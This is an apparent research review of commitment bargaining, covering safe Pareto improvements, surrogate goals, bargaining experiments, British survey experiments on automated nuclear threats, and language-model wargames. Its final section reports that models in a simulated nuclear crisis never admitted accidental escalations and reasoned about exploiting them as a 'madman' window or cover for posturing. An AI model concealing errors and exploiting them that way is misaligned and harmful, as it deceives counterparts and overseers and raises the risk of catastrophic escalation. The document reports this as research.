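| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should demand the desert exactly as often, and the countries don't need to predict how often that is. If each commission demanded it a quarter of the time, the countries would have fought in one case in sixteen, and each would gain 0.25 on average. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given a matching one, because otherwise an army could meet an unarmed leader.

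Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. This assumption generally fails if the representatives can make further commitments of their own, which is a serious restriction for AI agents. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Schelling's work on focal points is a reason to doubt this, because people often coordinate on whichever option has a salient name.

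Under these assumptions, deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete, so it can take an impractical amount of computation in large games. It becomes easy if the parties can assign to each combination of choices any outcome they could jointly bring about. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that rational players who can make their instructions depend on each other's can sustain any safe Pareto improvement, provided that default play gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The players still have to choose between improvements that may favour different sides.

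*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments. In one version of Chicken, two drivers get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The drivers agree to choose symbolically first, then to act and pay each other so that each receives half the original payoff for those choices plus 2.5. Every outcome is then better for at least one driver and worse for neither, and their incentives stay the same because all the gaps between payoffs are halved. If both choose to dare, they now get −2 each on average, which they can arrange by crashing with probability 5/12 and both swerving otherwise. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements available much more often.

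### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

A *surrogate goal* gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose a neighbour wants water rights and might threaten to black out a city to get them. The government hands the negotiations to an agent that cares slightly more about a worthless computer file than about keeping the city lit. Threatening to delete the file is then at least as effective as threatening the city, and the threat is easier to carry out. The neighbour asks for the same water rights, and the agent gives in as often as before. If the neighbour carries out its threat, because the agent refused or because a detector malfunctioned, only the file is lost.

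If the agent yielded less often to threats against the file than to threats against the city, the neighbour would go back to threatening the city. The government therefore has to delegate completely, because ministers who could overrule the agent would not give up water to save a file. Deterrence also requires complete delegation, because a threat against the file could stop an agent from breaking into a grid but would not stop a minister.

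In a *simulated conflict*, the parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. For example, they could hold a lottery that gives each side the disputed territory with the probability that it would have won the war. In the earlier dispute, A was bound to a demand of 0.65, each side would win a war half the time, and B refused if its cost of fighting was below 0.15. If a lottery replaces the war and B refuses in the same cases, A's average payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.594 and B's from 0.378 to 0.406. Together, these gains equal the average loss from war.

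But B has no selfish reason to refuse only in those cases. It values the lottery at 0.5 and accepting at 0.35, so it would rather refuse every time, which would make A's binding demand worthless. A will agree to the lottery only if it can check that B is bargaining as though the war were real.

### When agents would choose these schemes

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when taking part would be in each party's own interest. In their model, the parties submit programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, the two sides carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original programs.

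The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A insists on a 50% share, and B insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that each side try to take over without doomsday devices, which is still a fight but a much less destructive one.

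DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party always finds some renegotiation program at least as good as an ordinary one, provided it is certain that the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the parties can propose sets of acceptable outcomes, they can also guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the earlier game of chicken, that payoff is −1, compared with −1000 for a crash. The guarantee helps much less in a dispute over a pie that a clash would destroy, because each side's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, which is also what it would get from a clash.

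The proofs assume that the parties know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and choose their programs independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the last assumption may not be essential. It also thinks the method based on sets of outcomes needs reworking, because it offers a fallback even to a rival that bargains harder, which invites exploitation. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable code might also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks at schemes that need less transparency and rely on promises, such as a promise to disarm, that the other side can verify afterwards.

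Making conflict less destructive can also make everyone greedier. In the 60% game, where a clash left both sides with nothing, an AI gained by locking in its demand only if it thought there was less than a 20% chance that its rival had already done so. If a safe Pareto improvement gave each side 30% after a clash, an AI would gain by locking in at any chance below 50%. If it gave each side 40%, as much as they would get by yielding, neither would have any reason to hold back.

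Counterparts will therefore probably insist that the scheme not raise an agent's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under the weaker version, the agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme. Under the stronger version, that demand must also be the one it would have made if it had known the counterpart would refuse to take part. An agent that demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded 50% without the prospect of a less harmful conflict, meets the weaker version but not the stronger one. It is unclear which version counterparts would require.

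### How hasty commitments could rule these schemes out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it doesn't call this overwhelmingly likely because it worries about hasty early commitments. An agent already bound to set off a doomsday device whenever a rival refuses its demand cannot later agree to a simulated war instead. Surrogate goals, too, arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it fixes its demands first, knowing that future threats will target something worthless, it has little reason to keep those demands modest.

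Even a sensible safety rule could do damage. In one of the Center's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by adding an exception for surrogate goals that applied only when no human could be reached.

The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering such alternatives. Its researchers have found that models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They also worry that training models to avoid hasty commitments could go too far and delay the commitments that these schemes require.

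## Laboratory experiments: people given binding commitments and noisy signals

When economists gave people the power to bind themselves in the laboratory, most participants asked for about half, whereas in most of the models so far, a party with that power demands as much as it thinks it can get.

### Dividing 12 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, to play variants of the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide 12 euros, and a responder states the least they will accept. If the offer is below that minimum, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner every time, so nobody could build a reputation.

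A third of the pairs played this ordinary game. In another third, the responder first committed to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the rest, both sides committed simultaneously and then saw each other's commitments. The computer enforced every commitment, and nobody could revoke one.

A selfish responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, because the proposer gets only 2 if the deal fails. A selfish proposer has no reason to commit, since they can wait to see the responder's commitment and offer exactly that. In the experiment, no responder committed to 10 euros. The average commitment was 6.4 euros and the most common was 6. Proposers did commit when they could, and by the last rounds almost everyone on both sides committed to 5 or 6. Students were much greedier when making ordinary offers. About 80% of experienced proposers in the ordinary game claimed more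 than half, and seven of them claimed 10 euros or more at least once.

| | Responder's average payoff, last round | Proposer's average payoff, last round | Failed bargains, first round | Failed bargains, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | €3.6 | €5.9 | about a quarter | about a quarter |
| Responder commits | €5.9 | €5.7 | about a quarter | 3% |
| Both commit | €6.0 | €6.1 | about a third | close to 0 |

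The failure rates are approximate because they are calculated from Chlaß and Miettinen's fitted payoffs, using the fact that the two players share 12 euros if they agree and only 2 if they don't. Chlaß and Miettinen also estimated agreement separately, with similar results. By the end, a deal was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game if the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely if both players could.

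Commitment helped responders a great deal and did almost no harm to proposers, because fewer deals failed. But the students needed practice to get this benefit. Chlaß and Miettinen's trends suggest that when both sides could commit, more bargains failed in the first round than in the ordinary game, although they write that commitment made agreement more likely from the outset. Students who asked for too much lost a few euros and tried again with someone else. A government that irrevocably commits an AI agent may not get a second round, so the first-round failure rate is more relevant than the later ones.

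The game was also less prone to conflict than the one in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where both sides try to claim everything because each hopes that the other's attempt to commit will fail. In the experiment, attempts to commit never failed, and a proposer who stayed flexible could always prevent the deal from failing. The high rate of agreement is encouraging evidence about how people use commitments, but the experiment didn't test the case in which the theory predicts the most conflict.

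### Why people asked for half

A simple preference for equal shares cannot explain these results, because proposers in the ordinary game would have had it too. Chlaß and Miettinen favour two other explanations. One is reciprocity, in which people feel kindly towards someone who leaves them good options and spiteful towards someone who takes those options away.

Suppose a spiteful player counts every euro the other side gets as a loss of two thirds of a euro. If a responder commits to 7 euros, the proposer can get only 5, and accepting is worth 5 − 4.67, or 0.33. The proposer would rather let the deal fail and keep 2. A responder who foresees this commits to 6. In the ordinary game, a responder with the same feelings would still accept 4 euros, because the proposer keeps 2 euros after a rejection, which makes rejecting a weaker punishment. The same degree of spite therefore lets the proposer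 get 8 of the 12 euros in the ordinary game, but keeps the responder from getting more than 6 in the game with commitment. This is close to what the students did.

The other explanation is a concern for equal opportunity. In the ordinary game the proposer has many offers to choose from, while the responder can only accept or reject. A commitment narrows the proposer's choice, which makes the two sides more equal and gives the proposer less reason to compensate the responder. Chlaß and Miettinen gave the students a test of moral reasoning to look for this motive. Where only the responder could commit, proposers who reasoned in terms of equal rights claimed less, but this effect shrank as the commitment grew and disappeared at about 6 euros. The test did not predict what responders committed to, so the results support this explanation only for proposers.

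An AI agent without either motive would presumably behave more as the theory predicts. If it played this game with another such agent, it would take 10 euros and leave 2, and the deal would still go through. If it made the same commitment against a person with the feelings described above, the negotiation would break down. Agreement is therefore least likely when only one side is selfish.

People may resent a machine less, however. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, had 2,041 people from across the UK bargain with a computer program in a mock lawsuit over a defective phone, and told them that the program always made rational choices. Participants were surprisingly willing to accept offers that left them no better off than going to trial. People rarely accept such offers from another person. If this carries over to other disputes, a machine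 could demand more than a person without provoking a refusal, and its principal would have more reason to make it do so.

Some defendants in the mock lawsuit could also bind themselves to pay a penalty to a research fund if the case went to trial. With the penalty, a trial would cost a defendant 130 points with a strong case and 330 with a weak one, so accepting the penalty signaled a strong case. Trials became less common, partly because Guerra and colleagues had programmed the computer plaintiffs to respond rationally to the signal. Human plaintiffs turned down generous offers from defendants who could have bound themselves and didn't. Once a binding device is available, a party that prefers to stay flexible can look weak. That would put pressure on governments to bind their agents even if all of them would have been content without the option.

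### Keeping a way out

Chlaß and Miettinen's students could choose what to demand but not how firmly to commit. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose both, by naming a minimum and a cost for revoking it. A responder who demands 6 euros with a revocation cost of 2 would still gain by accepting 3, so the proposer has reason to test the demand with a lower offer. With a revocation cost of 6, the responder would gain nothing by accepting less.

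Fewer than 40% of responders chose a cost high enough to make their demand fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in to those who did. Responders who disliked unequal outcomes were especially likely to choose a cost that let them back down. This is some evidence that not everyone will commit as firmly as they can, though the responders who didn't were giving up money. An agent trained to maximise its payoff would presumably learn to choose the higher cost.

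In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues told some responders, before they committed, the smallest share their proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, this information did not change the responders' commitments. The argument for moving first in a commitment race assumes that the second mover will learn of the commitment and yield. If second movers ignore it, the first mover gains nothing and the two sides are more likely to end up with incompatible commitments.

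Chlaß and Miettinen did find some adjustment. Their responders committed to about 0.34 euros less when proposers could commit too, although they could not see the proposer's commitment before deciding. People may find it easier to be cautious about a possible clash than to give way to a rival who has already made a demand, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Sending someone else to bargain

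A delegate is the commitment device that most resembles an AI agent. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players in an ultimatum game send a delegate to bargain for them. When the other side could see the delegate's incentives, delegation benefited the player who used it, proposer or responder.

For responders, this fits Schelling's account, in which a delegate who visibly gains nothing from accepting a low offer can hold out more convincingly than the principal could. But proposers already make the final offer and don't need a commitment device, so something else must have raised their share. People may be slower to punish greed when it comes through a go-between. If so, a principal could profit from using an AI agent even if the agent wasn't bound to anything.

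When proposers could not observe the delegation, responders who used a delegate got less than those who bargained for themselves. According to Fershtman and Gneezy, proposers expected delegates to be more willing to accept a tough offer. A government might face the same problem if its agent cannot back down and the agent's instructions are secret. Its rival would expect the agent to give in, and so would make a demand that the agent was bound to refuse. The experiment did not include this kind of conflict, because the two sides never committed simultaneously.

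*To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) examines the danger of committing without knowing the other side's position. It tests a model in which two parties negotiate over a shared project and each privately knows its own cost of contributing. In the model, a commitment by one party makes agreement less likely. This effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for people who were not simply maximising their own payoff. Commitment may still have reduced agreement, but by an amount too small or variable for the experiment to detect. The result suggests that the model is a better guide to agents that pursue only their own payoff than to people.

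### Pretending to be obstinate

In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible bargainers pretend to be obstinate, and each side delays a deal by waiting for the other to concede. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested this by introducing bargainers who stuck to a fixed demand. Some participants copied them, as the model predicts, while others opened with a demand modest enough to give the obstinate bargainers what they wanted.

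However, people made aggressive demands more often than they should have, and their conflicts lasted longer than the model predicts. A few bound agents in a population could therefore cause larger losses than the model predicts, because bluffers hold out for longer than is good for them. Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful where people understand what makes some bargainers obstinate, as they would if everybody knew that some AI agents could not lower their demands.

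Students in Jena mostly asked for half, while many of Embrey and colleagues' participants asked for more. One possible reason is that the latter could bluff and then back down, whereas the Jena students were stuck with whatever they chose. Another is that they copied the obstinate bargainers' aggressive demand. If the first reason is right, irrevocable commitments might moderate people's demands, even though they make each clash more damaging.

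### When moves go wrong by chance

None of these bargaining experiments included false triggers. The closest laboratory evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, play it on a computer that sometimes reversed their moves. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was intended.

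In the main version, the computer reversed one move in eight. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment.

People were much more patient when they knew that accidents happened. In the treatment with the largest benefit, players whose partner defected for the first time kept cooperating 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% when one move in sixteen went wrong, and 66% when one in eight did. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

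Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how well each would do against that mix. Grim, the harshest of the cooperative strategies, is the closest to an irrevocable commitment with a sensitive trigger. It cooperates until either player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Grim3 also defects permanently, but only after three consecutive rounds in which either player defects. The table gives expected points per game when one move in eight is reversed.

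| Strategy | Partner gets 3 | Partner gets 4 | Partner gets 5 | Partner gets 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim: one defection ends cooperation for good | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Grim3: three bad rounds in a row end it for good | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-Tat: one defection for each defection | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-2-Tats: defects after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
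| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

When cooperation was most valuable, Grim earned about a fifth less than Tit-for-2-Tats. If two players both try to cooperate for eight rounds, there is an 88% chance that the computer will reverse at least one move and set off Grim's punishment. Grim3 punishes only after three bad rounds in a row, and the chance that reversed moves will cause this is about 6%. It therefore did nearly as well as the forgiving strategies, even though its punishment was just as permanent. Tit-for-Tat also did nearly as well, because it reacts immediately but resumes cooperating when the partner does. Grim did badly because it punishes after a single defection and never resumes cooperating.

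This suggests that an irrevocable threat might be tolerable if the agent had to see several violations before carrying it out. But the computer reversed each move independently, whereas a faulty relay can give the same false reading three times in a row.

Leniency was not worthwhile when cooperating gave the partner only 3 points. Grim earned more than all the lenient strategies, and always defecting earned the most. Lenient players also risk exploitation. Tit-for-2-Tats lets a partner defect every other round without punishment. In the treatment with the largest benefit, a strategy that opened with a defection and then played Tit-for-2-Tats would have earned 0.2% more than any strategy people used. The difference is so small that this may be why people didn't discover the strategy. A trained AI agent might discover it, particularly if it could practise against copies of its opponents.

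Grim2, which stops cooperating after two consecutive bad rounds, is harder to exploit. Without errors, a player could defect once and return to cooperating without being punished, but when errors are possible, an accident in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that in the treatment with the largest benefit, two Grim2 players have no reason to deviate if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%. Noise can make a threat that tolerates one bad round work better, provided that both sides know about the noise.

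Kindness does not seem to explain the players' patience. At the end of each session, they decided how much money to give to a stranger, and the generous ones were no more likely to overlook a first defection. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that people were lenient because it earned them more money. An AI agent without a sense of fairness might therefore still learn to tolerate apparent violations, though it would have less reason than the students in Jena to moderate its demands. Even people learned slowly, however. In the treatment with the largest benefit from cooperation, always defecting earned less than every other strategy in the table, but an estimated 23% of players still did it, and many of them cooperated so rarely that they probably never discovered that other strategies earned more.

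Camerer and colleagues replicated this result in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies.

### Stakes, subjects and accidents

The money at risk was small. A failed bargain in Jena cost a pair 10 euros between them, and a player who cooperated with a defector in Cambridge lost about 7 cents. Even Grim's permanent punishment lasted only until the game ended and the player met someone new. If a clash could ruin them, people might bind themselves more cautiously, or they might accept an unfair demand they would have rejected over a few euros. Either reaction would make breakdown less frequent, but the two would have opposite effects on how much a greedy party could gain by committing.

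Most of the evidence also comes from students, who may bargain differently from officials who answer to the public. Guerra and colleagues' larger and more varied sample helps, but their participants faced a computer program, so the results cannot show whether students and other adults bargain the same way with other people.

The biggest gap is that binding commitments and accidents appear in separate experiments. In Jena the computer enforced every commitment exactly as written, while in Cambridge players could forgive whenever they liked. A researcher could combine the two by programming the computer to occasionally misread an acceptable offer as too low and cancel the deal. If this happened to one acceptable offer in 20, it would cost a pair half a euro per bargain on average. Commitment raised the responder's payoff by 2.3 euros in the late rounds, so responders would still have good reason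 to commit. It is harder to predict how proposers would respond to the next commitment they faced after a computer error cancelled a fair deal.

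## Survey experiments: whether automated threats are believed

Automating a threat helps a government only if the target finds the automated version more convincing. Nobody has been able to measure this in a real crisis, but three survey experiments in Britain address a similar question. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked members of the public and Members of Parliament (MPs) how they would react to a Russian nuclear threat, and varied whether a person or a computer would carry it out. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), gives more detail on some of the results.

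### A Russian invasion of Estonia

In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to defend. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia in part because the Soviet Union had built the partly automatic Perimeter system.

Respondents read up to three versions of Putin's threat. In the ambiguous version, he warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In both explicit versions, he promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and AI systems would launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning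 systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft.

After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a direct measure of the threat's credibility. They also rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they would support British forces crossing it.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 UK citizens, who each read the ambiguous threat and then one of the explicit ones. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. The third, in October 2024, used this weaker wording with 117 MPs. Because the sample was so small, each MP read all three versions, with the explicit ones in random order.

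### What automation added

Mentioning nuclear weapons explicitly had a large effect on the public. In the first study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the ambiguous threat to 56% after the explicit one, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Some of this change may have come from answering the same questions twice, since everyone read the ambiguous version first.

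Comparing the two explicit threats avoids that problem, because Schwartz and Horowitz assigned them at random. Automation raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share of respondents strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
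| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up, probably by about 13 points | no clear change (up 0.6 points) |
| Willingness to cross the line | down | no clear change | down 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | up over 13 points | up | no clear change (up 1.6 points) |

The 13-point figure for the second study comes from *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a general audience. The article reports the figure for a sample of over 1,000 British citizens but does not identify the study. If it refers to the second study, the weaker wording did not reduce the threat's credibility. But the effect on willingness to cross the line, though still in the expected direction, was no longer statistically significant.

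Among MPs the pattern was reversed. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether a person or a computer was in charge, so automation did not make the threat measurably more credible. But they were nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten MPs in a sample of 117. Only the first study found that automation both made the threat more credible and reduced support for crossing the line.

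Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest". In the first study, 42% to 47% of the public, depending on the version, still supported crossing the line after an explicit threat, which is a high level of defiance for a threat that a computer would carry out automatically.

### Backing down without believing

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs would give way to a threat they found no more believable. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer during a crisis. They might then have backed down to rule out the worst outcome. For this explanation to hold, the MPs must have disliked not knowing the odds, which goes beyond ordinary caution, because an uncertain estimate of 39% is no worse than a confident one to someone who cares only about expected losses.

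The other explanation is that automation gives MPs an excuse to yield. An MP who wants to stay out of the war could tell voters that Russia had done something unprecedented, which sounds better than yielding to an ordinary threat. If this explanation is right, the automated system gives Russia leverage through British domestic politics, even if Putin could still cancel the launch.

The studies did not test either explanation. But even among the public, the threat's greater credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line in the first study, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

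### Fear of accidents

Automation also made the public more worried about a false trigger. In the first study, respondents rated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, without NATO crossing the line, over 13 points higher when the threat was automated.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might add to the pressure on the target, since brinkmanship works by making escalation seem possible. They say it might also discourage governments from building such a system, because leaders would worry about losing control of it and citizens might object.

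The target faces this risk even if it complies, so the risk alone doesn't add pressure to comply. Deterrence depends on the difference *h* − *a*, as in the power-grid example. Automation raised the public's estimates of deliberate and accidental use by roughly the same amount, so the difference hardly changed. It also changed little in the MPs' answers. Under human control, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if NATO crossed the line and the chance of accidental use at 26.3% if it didn't, a difference of about 12 points. With automation, the figures were 39.1% and 28.2%, a difference of about 11 points.

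On these numbers, automation gave neither group a better reason to comply. Fear of accidents would add to the pressure if complying ended the danger, for instance if Russia promised to turn the system off once NATO stood down. The scenario includes no such promise, though some respondents may have assumed one.

If the public's estimates are right, automation would be a very bad choice for Russia, because it would add 13 percentage points to the chance of using a nuclear weapon by mistake and shift British opinion only modestly. MPs saw no significant difference in accident risk, perhaps because they expect governments to test such systems thoroughly. Schwartz and Horowitz infer that leaders may be slightly less reluctant to adopt these systems than some people think. The data support this inference only weakly, since the MPs were judging a Russian system and not deciding whether to build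 a British one.

Specialists have tended to agree with the public. Onderco and Zutt (2021), in *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers, and concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk. Schwartz and Horowitz report that a large majority of the experts thought technologies such as AI make inadvertent nuclear escalation more likely. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the experts answered it before today's language models existed. Onderco and Zutt were already presenting their findings in October 2020, according to VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*. They also asked a much broader question than whether a government should let a computer launch a weapon.

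### What explicit threats cost the threatener

In the first study, explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous than the ambiguous threat did. They also made people more willing to increase defence spending "significantly" and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Russia could therefore win a crisis with an explicit threat but face a better-armed opponent some years later. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a leader may discount this because the leverage is immediate and the rearmament takes time.

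Putin's explicit threats mentioned only missiles and strike aircraft, but they also made respondents less willing to help Estonia by other military means.

Automation did not significantly worsen any of the long-term negative consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that it would, and they suggest that any explicit nuclear threat already raised alarm about Russia so much that automation could add little. A government that has already decided to make an explicit threat would therefore seem to provoke little extra hostility abroad by automating it. But leaders often prefer to stay vague, and if they automate, they also take on all the hostility that comes with being explicit.

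Vague threats may work quite well. An essay from ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, argues that ambiguous threats are meant to make nuclear use impossible to rule out, which doesn't require making it seem likely. The MPs' answers fit this argument. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, so making the threat explicit and automating the launch together added less than five percentage points.

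### A system everyone knows is switched on

The automated version ends with a statement that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that the launch system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz included this so that they could compare strong forms of both explicit threats. Their results therefore show the effect of automating a threat once the target accepts that the automation is real, and persuading the target of that may be the hardest part.

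A real government would struggle to provide that proof. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it is unlikely to show a rival the source code, which might reveal a weakness, and that leaders are known to dislike giving up control over important decisions. If automated threats work better than ordinary ones, a government also has a reason to announce a system it hasn't built, and rivals who understand this will discount the announcement.

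A target might think there is only a 50% chance that the system is on, and otherwise treat the threat like an ordinary explicit one. If people average the two cases, the first study's 12.3-point gain shrinks to about six points. At a 25% chance, it shrinks to about three, which a survey of this size might not detect.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a reasonable chance that the system exists could be enough to make a government consider backing down. That is plausible when the government could lose a city, but their experiments can't confirm it, because they gave participants no official reason to doubt that the system was on. They say a public test, a leader's reputation for telling the truth about such systems, evidence from spies, or desperation on the battlefield could make a claim of automation more believable. An autocrat who distrusts the army might also be more convincing, since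 automation would remove the risk of soldiers refusing an order.

Even with official confirmation, MPs thought it more likely than not that Russia would not fire. They may have expected the system to fail, or Putin to turn it off in time. None of the versions, including the wording the MPs read, rules out his turning it off. The experiments therefore compare automated threats with human ones, but don't directly test the effect of making a threat irrevocable. A more direct test would tell half of the respondents that Putin could still cancel the launch and the other half that he couldn't.

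### From a questionnaire to a crisis

Respondents answered in safety, without advisers or allies to consult. Most would have no say in the decision, and Schwartz and Horowitz concede that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

They defend the use of public samples by citing the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 experimental effects measured in both elites and the public. Over 98% of the effects had the same sign in both groups, and almost 90% did not differ in size. This is good evidence that politicians answer surveys much as other people do, but no evidence that either group would behave in a crisis as it does in a survey. Despite the general similarity, the MPs and the public differed on automated threats.

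Public opinion could still matter by influencing the people who decide. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, and it made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them. A British government under a Russian threat would probably notice if a fifth of the public, rather than a tenth, strongly opposed intervention.

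Training may weaken the effect of automation on the officials who advise that government. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study from April 2026, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with a similar sample of the public from several countries. It found that the cadets were less likely to trust an algorithm's advice too much or to dismiss it too readily. However, these algorithms were advising their users, whereas the British respondents were judging an enemy's machine.

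Survey answers about autonomous weapons also depend heavily on the scenario respondents are given. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that observational studies often find public opposition to such weapons, while experiments in the United States suggest that support varies with the context. Many of those experiments use terrorists as the target, which may inflate approval. The Estonian scenario could also distort answers, in either direction. Britain's treaty obligation gives respondents a reason to defy the threat, but Russia's losses in Ukraine make it look willing to endure almost anything.

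War games resemble a crisis more closely than surveys do, because players must choose moves and deal with an opponent's replies. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which military officers, officials and academics played through a tense confrontation. Some groups learned of a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had this cyber weapon went on to launch a nuclear attack. The Estonian survey did not include the option of hacking. A government facing a real automated launch system might try to disable it before deciding whether to cross the line, and the system could misclassify the intrusion as the start of an attack.

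## Simulated crises: language models facing accidents and threats

Wargames with people are slow and expensive, so researchers can seldom repeat one often enough to measure the effect of an accident. Language models can play both sides of a crisis many times, and they write out their reasons before they act. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated clash between the United States and China. The models in both studies are long out of date. There are newer studies from 2026, and one of them is more relevant to irrevocable threats because it built accidents into the game.

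### Twenty-one nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously, and each saw the other's signal only afterwards, together with the action the other had taken, so a warning could influence only later turns.

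The models chose from 30 described actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on population centres. Each action had a score that the models did not see. Returning to pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration 125, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, and full nuclear war 1,000. Territory generally shifted towards the side whose action scored higher, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright.

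Any action scoring 125 or more had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of going wrong, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. An accident pushed the action one to three rungs up the ladder, so a model that decided to move tactical nuclear weapons forward could end up firing one. Only the side whose action went wrong knew that it was an accident, though it could say so publicly afterwards. Such accidents resemble the earlier patrol vessel case, in which one crew opened fire in panic.

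### Accidents that nobody admitted

The 46 accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Each model received notice of its own accidents and a prompt to consider telling its rival, but no model ever said that an escalation was unintended. Some looked for an advantage in their accidents instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents "provides a 'madman' window", since the rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

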